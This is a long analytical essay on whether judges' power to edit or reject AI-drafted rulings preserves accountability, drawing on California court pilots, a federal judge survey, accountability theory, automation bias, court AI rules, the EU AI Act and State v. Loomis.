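# Human oversight of AI in courts: whether a judge's power to edit or reject AI output preserves accountability

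## AI drafting in courts and the argument for a judicial veto

Courts in several countries have begun to give judges and their staff software that reads case files and writes about them. Most of it runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its output ranges from hearing transcripts to complete rulings that need only a signature. An AI draft is a ruling, order or memo that a language model has written, in whole or in part, for a judge to review.

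Courts that try AI drafting tools tend to assure the public that a judge can edit, reject or ignore the output before it has any legal effect, so the judge still makes the decision and answers for it. This power is called the judicial veto. How well it protects accountability depends a good deal on what the tools do and when in a case the judge first sees their output.

### What the tools do between filing and ruling

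Many of the AI tools judges use help them read the filings in a new case. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, described how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas, uploads the filings and gets back a timeline of events and a list of the parties' claims. This used to take a law clerk (a lawyer who assists the judge) up to an hour. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she uses AI to summarise transcripts before settlement conferences. Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeals court, uses it to search long trial records and summarise testimony, with each result pointing back to the record. Transcription and translation are also clerical uses of AI.

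Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, uses AI for legal research, asking it for the controlling authorities on a subject, meaning the statutes and precedents that bind her court. Newer systems work as agents that plan a search, browse, download documents and write up what they find. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked one such agent, Claude Fable 5, whether a federal agency had answered the public's objections to the withdrawal of its environmental review rules. In 18 minutes, the agent found a docket of 88,800 comments, read about 1,200 pages of them and wrote a structured memo with checkable citations. Ho and Martin then reviewed the agent's steps and found that it had fetched only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo would have had no sign that anything was missing.

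Before a hearing, some judges ask AI to suggest questions for the lawyers. Rodriguez also asks it for weak points in a plaintiff's argument. Goddard uses AI this way in technical cases. She says of its suggestions, "Some of it is junk, right?", but finds that weighing them helps her think.

Criminal courts also use an older tool, the risk score, which is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Judges receive it as advice when deciding on bail or a sentence. A risk score has no text to edit, so the judge either follows it or departs from it, and a departure is called an override. Ho and Martin note that South Korea's Supreme Court is developing a language model for use in sentencing, with internal court data.

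At the far end of the range, AI drafts the ruling itself, and it matters whether the judge decides the outcome first. Rodriguez sometimes has AI write up a ruling, but only after he has decided the outcome, and only in areas of law he knows well. The software's role is then close to a typist's. In California trial courts, a written ruling often comes before the final decision. Judges issue tentative rulings, which the parties see before the hearing and the judge may still change. If software drafts the tentative ruling from the filings, the judge may read a proposed answer before forming one, and accountability then depends much more on the judge's power to edit or reject the draft.

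### The Learned Hand tests in Los Angeles and Riverside

Two California courts are testing a tool that covers most of this range. Its maker, Learned Hand, is named after an American judge and builds software only for courts. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, is a former federal law clerk. A judge or staff attorney uploads the case materials, and the software organises the record, does research, analyses the arguments, drafts, and checks citations, with a workflow for each type of motion. In its March 2026 announcement, Learned Hand promised that every output would link to its source in the case file. The software can also imitate a judge's style from writing samples, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which retold reporting by the Los Angeles Times. It uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company tests for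 bias and accuracy but had published no results by late May, when CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) appeared.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. Its contract for an AI drafting tool is worth roughly $314,000. The pilot began in February 2026 and should run into early 2027. Six civil judges, about 1% of the court's judicial officers, have access, along with their research attorneys. For now, the court limits the tool to certain civil motions, including those for summary judgment (deciding a case without trial) and for approval of class-action settlements. Judges in the pilot must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

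Riverside County's test is much smaller. Seven civil and probate attorneys on the court's staff use the tool under a $10,000 agreement, mainly for research memos that help judges reach decisions. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that nobody there uses it to draft tentative rulings.

Neither court has described any measure of what judges do with a draft once they have it, such as how often they change the result or how many planted errors they find. Los Angeles evaluates the tool every quarter. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, did not describe the evaluation to CalMatters, but a spokesperson later wrote that the court holds the software to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing that a judge can use, and reliable work. Riverside has set no thresholds for expansion. Galkin's core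 question is "Does this help staff", and whether it advances what they are trying to do. Both courts' criteria concern the draft or the people who use the tool to prepare one.

Both courts' policies require judges and staff to disclose their use of generative AI only when it has written an entire document. State rules direct judges to consider disclosure, Slayton said, but do not require it. Los Angeles judges must also edit every draft. An edited draft is no longer entirely the work of AI, so a judge who follows the editing rule will rarely, if ever, have to disclose anything. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

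The Los Angeles contract also extends beyond civil motions. It includes a roadmap for tests in the criminal, family and probate divisions, and it permits use on two kinds of criminal motion. Motions to suppress determine what evidence the prosecution may use at trial, and motions for post-conviction relief let convicted people seek release. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called this his "greatest concern" because a mistake could imprison or free the wrong person.

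At a luncheon in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as the product of racial bias. According to one judge who attended, the software would generate a tentative decision on whether a petition should advance, for a judge to consider. Slayton and Klapper denied that the court plans this. A court spokesperson then confirmed that the contract permits it, but said no such work had begun.

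In Riverside, Klapper had proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes". A court executive said disputes over discovery and attorney fees caused the most pain. For criminal cases, the court pointed to those with the largest paper records, including death penalty habeas petitions, in which a prisoner challenges the lawfulness of a death sentence or the conviction behind it. Neither court has said that any of these criminal uses has started. A summary saves the most time on the files that take longest to read, but a judge would also have the most trouble checking the summaries of those files.

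Accounts conflict on how the Los Angeles judges are currently using AI. Slayton told CalMatters that the six judges and their attorneys mainly use the tool to conduct research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Jessner, who is testing the tool, and two other judges told Wu that they use AI to help draft rulings and orders. Yet a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool is being tested on motions that judges have already decided, not on live cases, and that the court is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use. In the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (June 2026), Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the civil division, said the fear that judges are using generative AI to draft orders "is not true".

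Most of this is consistent if judges are generating practice rulings on closed motions. They would then be helping to draft tentative rulings, in a sense, without affecting any litigant. But a rule about editing a draft before it becomes a tentative ruling has no purpose on a motion decided months ago, and the contract allows tests on live cases. Perhaps the rule is meant for a later phase, but the public record does not settle the question.

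If the pilot uses closed motions, it can test the software well, because each AI draft can be compared with a human ruling. But it is a poor way to test the veto, because the motions have already been decided and how closely the judge reads a draft doesn't affect the outcome.

### How common judicial use of AI is

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures for the United States, from a survey of federal judges. Northwestern University (2026) described it as the first such survey, to the team's knowledge, to use a random sample. The researchers selected 502 judges from a population of 1,738, keeping the proportions of four types of judge, and sent them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 responses, a response rate of 22.3%.

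A little over 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Very few reported a use that came close to delegating a ruling. Two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that are filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Another 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8% ticked "make decisions".

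Drafting of the kind Learned Hand offers was rare in federal chambers a year ago, or at least rarely admitted. There are reasons to treat the figure as a minimum. Judges with an interest in AI, or with something to hide about it, may have been more or less willing to answer. Fifteen respondents said in one answer that they do not use AI in their work and in another that they use particular AI tools. Models have also improved a great deal since December 2025. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, is a co-author of the survey, though only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw responses.

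The judges' answers about their staff fit the argument for a veto less well. Judges reported more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, with legal research at 39.8%, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report that use than to exaggerate it. Some did not know, and one wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." Another judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool to redo a memo she had just finished; ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI version did not exist. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a third permitted it. Most said court administrators had not offered them AI training or were unsure whether they had. A judge who does not know that a language model wrote a memo can still reject it, but has no particular reason to check whether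 the cases it cites are real.

The respondents used AI products made for lawyers more than general chatbots, and they used Westlaw's AI research tool most. Their familiarity with Westlaw may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its AI tools. When Ho and Martin used a Westlaw tool to compare ten states' open-meetings laws in August 2026, it analysed a Pennsylvania statute on municipal pension funding instead of the state's open-meetings act, and returned no answer for Tennessee, which has such a law. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but it did better on at least seven of the ten states.

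### The argument in four premises

People who defend these tools rarely lay out their case in one piece. Its parts are scattered through press releases, letters and interviews, and put together they make an argument with four premises:

1. The judge keeps the power to change or refuse any output.
2. The time saved comes from drafting and routine work, not from review.
3. Judges who review catch the errors that matter.
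4. A judge who signs a decision can be made to answer for it.

Together, these premises imply that accountability is preserved. The premises about power and signing concern law and institutions, and a lawyer could check them in a library. The other two concern how busy people behave, so they could be true in one courthouse and false in another.

Court leaders put nearly all their emphasis on the judge's power to reject AI output. "As always, judges make the final decisions," Klapper said in the joint announcement with the Los Angeles court, where Slayton added that generative AI "will not make judicial decisions or replace judicial discretion". Riff repeated the point in April in *No 'Horror' here* (2026) and in September in *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026), where he wrote that "it will always be human judicial officers making the adjudicative decisions". Engineers would call this arrangement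 a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews each output of an automated system before it takes effect.

Critics mostly accept this premise. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge who wants courts to stop paying for such software, argues in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) that California law already reserves judging for human beings. Critics worry that judges will have the power to reject AI output but not use it. A judge who approves an output without examining it closely enough to find a reason to refuse is rubber-stamping, and outside observers cannot distinguish this from agreement.

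Defenders of AI drafting say judges can work faster without neglecting their duties because the time saved comes from work that never needed a judge. Rodriguez's example is the chronology, which AI now produces at once. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that a judge who starts from a draft can add facts and case law to it, which "always reduces the time, as opposed to starting from scratch". Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, adds that with administrative work out of the way, judges would have more time for the issues that the parties contest (Albright, in *Judges On AI*). On this account, the time saved allows better review. Routine work is easy to separate from review when the draft is a standard notice, but harder when it is a summary of the evidence, because the judge would need to read the evidence to discover that the summary is wrong.

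The claim that reviewing judges catch errors rests largely on features of the software. Links take the reader from a sentence to its source. Learned Hand also checks every sentence of a generated order against the sources it cites, and Klapper's pitch is that judges need not trust the company because "you can actually verify it yourself". Judge Schlegel, who uses AI, tells colleagues to treat it like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything. Judge Goddard, who also uses AI, and her clerks check for invented cases before an order goes out.

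All of this makes checking easier for a judge who sets out to check. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. This would explain how two federal judges came to issue rulings with invented quotations, which they later withdrew. Even a judge who reads the draft carefully may be influenced by it. KFI AM 640 quoted an anonymous Los Angeles judge outside the pilot as saying that even if you do not adopt the AI's tentative decision, "psychologically that has become your reference point". Links don't prevent this, and they do little to help a judge notice a relevant case that the draft omits.

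Finally, supporters of the veto argue that the judge signs the ruling and bears the consequences, whoever wrote the first draft. The Los Angeles court's spokesman compares the tool to the research attorneys and law clerks who have long helped judges with drafts while leaving the decision to the judge. Kralik gives perhaps the best statement of this premise, although he is arguing against the software. He concedes that human judges get tired and make stupid mistakes, but they sit in public and must defend their reasoning in person. The Courts of Appeal can correct them, and the state's Commission on Judicial Performance can bring charges. Litigants, he argues, have no such recourse against the programmers.

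A defender of the veto can accept that and reply that this is why a judge signs. Kralik answers that the parties must also be told when a judge has used such a program, and must be able to examine it, as they can look up anything a judge finds on Westlaw. Neither Los Angeles nor Riverside requires this for a draft that a judge has edited.

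## What it means for a judge to be accountable

Kralik's case for human judges rests on other people's power to question and correct them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens builds on the same idea in a general definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a person or a body such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

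Consequences must be possible, but they don't have to occur. Bovens argues that without that possibility, the actor is just volunteering information. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and they include a forum's power to block or amend a decision. A reversal on appeal therefore counts, even if the judge faces no other consequence.

Bovens separates accountability from transparency, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. He also separates it from control, which is broader and includes orders and budgets that steer people in advance without requiring them to explain anything. By this standard, the Los Angeles rule that judges must edit every AI draft is a control on judges. It makes them accountable only if somebody can ask them whether they followed it and can act on the answer.

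### The forums judges answer to, and the limits of independence

The Consultative Council of European Judges' *Opinion No. 18* (2015) applies the idea to courts. Judges are accountable in the sense that they must explain their decisions and conduct, but they are not subordinate to a government or parliament. They owe this explanation first to the parties, then to the other branches of the state and, through them, to society. A losing party can read the judge's reasons and appeal. The public can attend the hearing and read the judgment. If a judge behaves improperly, a disciplinary body can act, and in serious cases so can the criminal courts.

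Judicial independence limits how far judges can be held accountable. *The principles of judicial accountability*, a guide from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, compares judges with football managers, who can expect to lose their jobs over bad results. A judge who could lose their job over an unwelcome ruling would have a reason to please whoever controlled that job. Scotland had this problem until 2000, because its temporary criminal judges served twelve-month terms and the minister who effectively decided whether to renew them also headed the prosecution service.

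Most legal systems try to shield judges from personal consequences for their decisions. In England and Wales, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Accountability of the Judiciary*, the complaints system covers judges' personal conduct but not their rulings, and nobody can sue a High Court judge over a judicial act done in good faith. The Consultative Council of European Judges regards appeal as the only way, in principle, to hold judges to account for their decisions, unless they acted in bad faith. California gives its trial judges less protection because they stand for election, and voters can remove them over an unpopular ruling.

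Judges don't take questions about their cases afterwards, either. They sometimes give interviews, but never to comment on a particular decision, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Other forms of accountability*. The questioning stage of Bovens's definition is therefore weak for judges. A tenant who loses a case cannot call the judge to ask, "Did you read my evidence?" An appeal court can examine the ruling and the record, but it does not normally cross-examine the judge. Judges must do nearly all their explaining in the hearing and the written reasons, so it matters where those reasons came from.

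### Attribution, answerability and control

When a court says that the judge remains responsible for an AI-assisted ruling, it could mean any of three things.

Attribution means that a decision is legally the named judge's own. A signature alone establishes it, whatever happened beforehand. Answerability is the judge's duty to explain the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Control means that the judge would have ruled differently if they had viewed the case differently. The power to reject a draft makes control possible, but a judge who never forms a view of the case does not exercise that control.

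In large organisations, the person who answers for a decision is often not the person who made it. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what. One remedy is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, so that a minister answers to parliament for an official's mistake that the minister may never have heard of. Outsiders then don't need to trace each person's part. Bovens thinks this remedy becomes unfair when punishment follows, and prefers to judge individuals on what they contributed, as medical tribunals do with doctors.

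The judicial veto borrows the minister's arrangement. The parties know whom to hold responsible, but they don't learn what shaped the result.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, ran focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One participant thought that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and therefore have to check all of it. For that judge, having their name on a ruling creates a duty to control its contents. The usual assurance about AI instead treats the judge's name as evidence that the judge was in control.

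### Three judges and one draft

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over an injury. The landlord asks for summary judgment because the tenant missed the deadline for suing, and a language model drafts an order granting it. The draft's facts, law and result are all correct. Now imagine three judges who each have this case and sign the draft without changing a word.

Judge Adams read the filings and concluded that the claim was late, then asked for a draft only to help with the wording. Judge Brown started with the draft, then checked the dates against the filings, read the cases it cited, looked for an exception that might extend the deadline, and agreed with the result. Judge Clark glanced at the draft's title and signed it.

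Some judges already use Adams's method. *Automation as Delegation of Power* (Carnat, 2025) cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who make an initial decision, have a language model write the reasoning, and then revise it. Rodriguez works in much the same way in Texas. A judge who receives an AI draft of a tentative ruling before deciding anything starts from the same position as Brown and Clark.

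In all three courtrooms, the order is legally the judge's own, so attribution is the same. Formal answerability is also the same, because the tenant receives the same reasons and has the same right to appeal, and an appeal court would uphold the order in each case.

The difference appears if the draft is wrong. Suppose the tenant was 16 when the injury happened, the law paused the deadline until adulthood, and the draft didn't account for this. Adams could have noticed it in the filings before seeing the software's answer. If he had, the draft would have contradicted a decision he had already made. Brown would have had a good chance of catching the error because she looked for exceptions, although she had already seen the wrong answer. Clark would have signed the draft, so his power to reject it, which was the same as the others', would not have affected the result.

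There is a decent argument that Clark has not wronged the tenant when the draft is right. If accountability exists to produce correct rulings, this ruling needed no correction, because the tenant lost for the correct reason. The tenant was going to lose anyway and would have gained nothing from an extra hour of Clark's attention.

The opposing argument is that the tenant was entitled to a judge's decision and did not get one. Bovens's definition favours this view because it requires the actor to explain their conduct. An order stating that "the court finds" the claim late gives a false account of what Clark did, and the tenant has no way of discovering this. Clark himself could not explain why the claim failed without first reading the order. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the phrase "unowned judgment" for decisions shaped by AI that no accountable person or institution is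 prepared to stand behind. Clark is legally responsible for the order, but he can hardly be prepared to defend it when he has not read it.

Another practical objection to Clark's habit is that it does no visible harm while the drafts are right, so nobody would have a reason to investigate it. The first sign of trouble would be a wrong order that a party could afford to appeal.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) summarizes advice to New York's judges that they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. Adams delegated only drafting, which the advice allows, but Clark also delegated the judgment. Brown's case is harder to classify because the model made the first attempt at a judgment and she then tested it. I would call the result her own if her checking could have changed it. Legal tests for real human involvement have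 to draw a line somewhere between her and Clark.

### Whether the reasons must be the judge's own

Written reasons let the losing party see why it lost and give an appeal court something to test. An accurate AI draft can serve both purposes. The argument that judges should work out their own reasons depends instead on how writing them affects the decision.

Judges sometimes change a result when they try to justify it and find they can't. One participant in Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's focus groups described thinking the result through as "a critical part of writing the clever bit of a judgement". Most of the Supreme Court judges said they write their own judgments. One goes back to the individual documents even when an assistant has prepared a chronology.

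This check works because it is hard to write good reasons for a bad result. A language model can do it much more easily, since it can argue fluently for either side. A judge who decides first and then asks the model for supporting reasons may never face the difficulty that would have made him reconsider. So although Adams had the most control over the result, he could end up giving reasons that played no part in his decision. The tenant might, for example, read about a precedent that Adams had never considered.

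Polished reasons are poor evidence that a judge did the reasoning, because a reader would struggle to tell them from a model's. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model an appeal that two legal scholars, Spamann and Klöhn, had used in earlier experiments with judges and law students. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which way precedent pointed. The judges, students and model all explained their decisions in a short paragraph, and the researchers found the explanations roughly similar in clarity and sophistication. That is only their impression of some very short texts, and a full ruling would offer more clues.

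One objection is that the reasons human judges give were never a faithful record of their thinking. Spamann and Klöhn found three instances in which a judge's decision did not match the judge's stated reasoning. Legal realists have long suspected that judges often reach a result by intuition and look for support later. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the worry that judges could choose whatever they want and "merely justify those choices after the fact". As a remedy, it proposes reversing the roles of judge and AI, with a model trained on the relevant precedents checking whether the judge's reasoning is a plausible extension of them.

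Judges also don't always write their own rulings. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen contrast British Supreme Court judges, who tend to write their own judgments, with US Supreme Court judges, who rely more on their clerks. Appeal courts have also ruled on orders that judges copied from one side's lawyers. Anyone who accepts an opinion that a clerk wrote to support the judge's hunch will find it hard to object to Adams.

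I think this reply answers the demand that judges write their own reasons, but it does not defend Clark. Even a judge who decides on instinct must then find reasons that the law accepts, and sometimes there are none. This limits judges' power even when somebody else writes the reasons, provided that the judge reads them and would change the ruling if they failed. It is therefore sensible to require judges to adopt the reasons, which means understanding them, believing that they support the result, and being ready to rule differently if they do not. Brown meets this requirement, but Adams meets it only if he read the draft as carefully as he had read the filings.

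Judges disagree about how much of a ruling this should cover. One participant in the focus groups complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of the facts, the statute and case law, and the parties' arguments, and would happily leave all of that to AI. Judges who hear trials were warier about the facts, since finding them may depend on who is telling the truth. A judge with county court experience called this the main part of the job. The study had only 12 participants, most of them from the higher courts, so it shows that both opinions exist but not how common they are. The trial judges' objection is weaker for motions decided on written papers, as many civil motions are.

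### The moral crumple zone

Clark's case suggests that a judge can escape scrutiny too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worried about people who receive too much of it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

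One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which needs those readings, handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Investigators listed poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and insufficient training among the causes, along with the crew's mistakes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

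US aviation rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, which is close to what courts say about judges. Elish also notes that when regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

A rule that judges must review every AI draft could have the same effect. Once review is compulsory, any error in a signed ruling counts as the judge's failure to review the draft properly, and the company that supplied it can say it promised only a draft.

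But a judge is in a far stronger position than those pilots. A judge does not have to sign a ruling in four minutes while alarms sound, and can put the draft aside and read the file, or refuse to use the software at all. Judges also have protections that the operators Elish describes lacked. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges, although the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's own emergency braking was switched off. A judge who signs a bad AI draft in good faith will usually face a reversal and some embarrassment, while the litigant may suffer much more.

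So I doubt that the crumple zone fits a judge who has time to read. It fits better when judges have less time. If a court came to expect twice as many rulings because drafts were available, its judges could still reject a draft but would have less time to find a reason to. The crumple zone also fits court staff better than judges. A research attorney who gives a judge a faulty AI memo is convenient to blame because the attorney lacks a judge's status and security of tenure.

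Blame also depends on the kind of error. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer got most of the blame, partly because the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. A judge can catch an invented citation by looking it up, so it seems fair to blame a judge who didn't. A precedent that the software failed to find is closer to the Therac-25 case, since nothing in the draft would show that it was missing.

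England's Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds that nobody can properly be accountable for something outside their responsibility. If cases are delayed because there are too few courtrooms or judges, the Lord Chancellor, the minister who funds the courts, has to answer for it. On the same principle, the officials who choose an AI tool and set the workload of the judges who use it should answer for errors that those judges had no realistic chance of finding.

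## What the power to edit or reject gives a judge

The argument for AI drafting starts from the premise that the judge can still change or reject any output. This is hard to dispute legally, because no ruling takes effect until a judge issues it, and judges could reject bad drafts long before there were rules about AI. The newer rules mostly assume that judges have this power and add duties, some much stronger than others, about how to use it.

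### What court rules require before a judge signs

Judges in England and Wales have had published guidance on AI since December 2023. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, their lead judge for AI, added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge "remains fully accountable" (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*).

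This goes further than the Los Angeles rule that judges must review and edit AI drafts. It also covers summaries and chronologies, and it makes judges check whether the output is true, which editing alone does not require.

New York's rules are mandatory too. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to every judge and employee of the state's courts. They may use only approved AI products, must complete a training course before using them, and must "thoroughly review" any output. Judges may not delegate their decisions to anyone or anything else.

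The advice that New York judges may delegate drafting but not judgment fits this policy, but only the ban on delegating judgment is explicit. The policy lets AI "assist" with a judge's work, and it neither explicitly permits nor bans using AI to draft rulings. It gives policy memos, letters, speeches and job descriptions as examples of documents AI can help draft, and warns that general-purpose AI programs are not suitable for legal writing.

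California's rules on generative AI are stricter for court staff than for judges deciding cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it, and the policy must require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct its errors. These policies need to cover judges only for work other than deciding cases. Under a separate standard, a judge who uses AI to decide a case "should" take the same steps. A research attorney who prepares a memo with AI must therefore take steps to check it, while the judge who relies on that memo in a ruling is only advised to. Judicial independence may explain the difference, since a council that dictated how judges reach their decisions would invite objections.

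The California standard also covers AI material that other people prepare for the judge. That helps only if the judge knows AI was involved, and some federal judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know what their staff used. Sawicki (2026), in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, found that most of California's 58 superior courts had chosen to allow generative AI by March 2026. Each court can set stricter terms than the state does, as Los Angeles did with its editing rule.

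Judge Clark, who signed the order against the tenant after glancing at its title, would have broken the rules in England and New York. In California, he would have ignored a recommendation in the statewide AI rules. Judge Brown, who started from the draft and then tested it, would probably have complied in all three places, because neither New York's policy nor California's requires a judge to read the filings before the draft.

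### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the software as well as the people who use it. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Purely administrative tools are not classed as high-risk.

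The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, even if it handles only small claims or undisputed debts, because it operates so close to the decision. Software that selects precedents to fit the facts of a case and suggests how they apply is also high-risk. Its examples of uses that are not high-risk include transcription, assigning cases to judges by workload, and building a chronology from the evidence.

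A court cannot take a drafting tool out of the high-risk class by promising that a judge will review its work. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, although the Act requires it once a tool is classed as high-risk. The draft dates from May 2026 and will not be binding even in its final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Court leaders in Los Angeles offer the judge's final say as the main reason not to worry about the software, whereas in the Commission's scheme it is one of several duties, and the supplier has to make it workable.

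The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out that duty. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any situation. The design must also enable that person to "remain aware" of automation bias. A judge could be aware of the bias and still succumb to it, and nothing in the article obliges the judge to look for errors.

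The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whereas a draft judgment needs only one person's confirmation.

The organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes.

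None of these duties applies to court software yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, any legal duty for a European court to oversee a drafting tool it buys must come from other law.

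### State v. Loomis

American courts had to decide how far a judge's discretion protects a defendant from automated advice well before language models could draft a ruling. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

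The report officials prepared for Loomis's sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant with a group of people who have similar histories. It gives separate scores, from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, the risk of reoffending in general, and the risk of reoffending violently. He scored as high-risk on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

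The trial judge, Scott Horne, nevertheless cited them when he refused probation. His reasons were the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not test whether his scores were accurate because the program's workings were a trade secret. He also objected that the scores took account of his gender and that comparing him with a group denied him an individual sentence. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges knew very little about how COMPAS made the comparison and did not even know whether the group came from Wisconsin. Horne replied that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings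 and would have passed the same sentence without them.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score within certain limits. Horne had acted properly, it found, because he had explained that other, independent factors supported his decision, so the score had not been "determinative". A concurring opinion stated the limit more sharply, saying that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

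Horne's own statement was the only evidence of what he would have done without the score. He gave it while defending his sentence, and nobody could rerun the hearing without the score to check. He may well have been right, since he did not believe Loomis's account of the shooting and was entitled to treat those charges as a serious aggravating factor. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who welcomed much of the ruling, doubted that judges could follow it. He said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score makes a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

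Defenders of AI drafting can cite *Loomis* for the idea that a judge may lawfully take advice from a machine so long as the judge makes the decision. The case is much less useful for testing whether the judge did so. A risk score is only a number, so the judge has to find other reasons for the sentence, and an appeal court can check whether those reasons would support it without the score. An AI draft contains both the result and the reasons, so an appeal court looking for other factors that supported the ruling would find them in the draft itself.

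### When a human step does not count

European data protection law has a stricter test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under official guidance issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An organisation therefore can't avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve" on each result.

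The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions about anyone, because any harm came from the independent decision of the bank that used the score.

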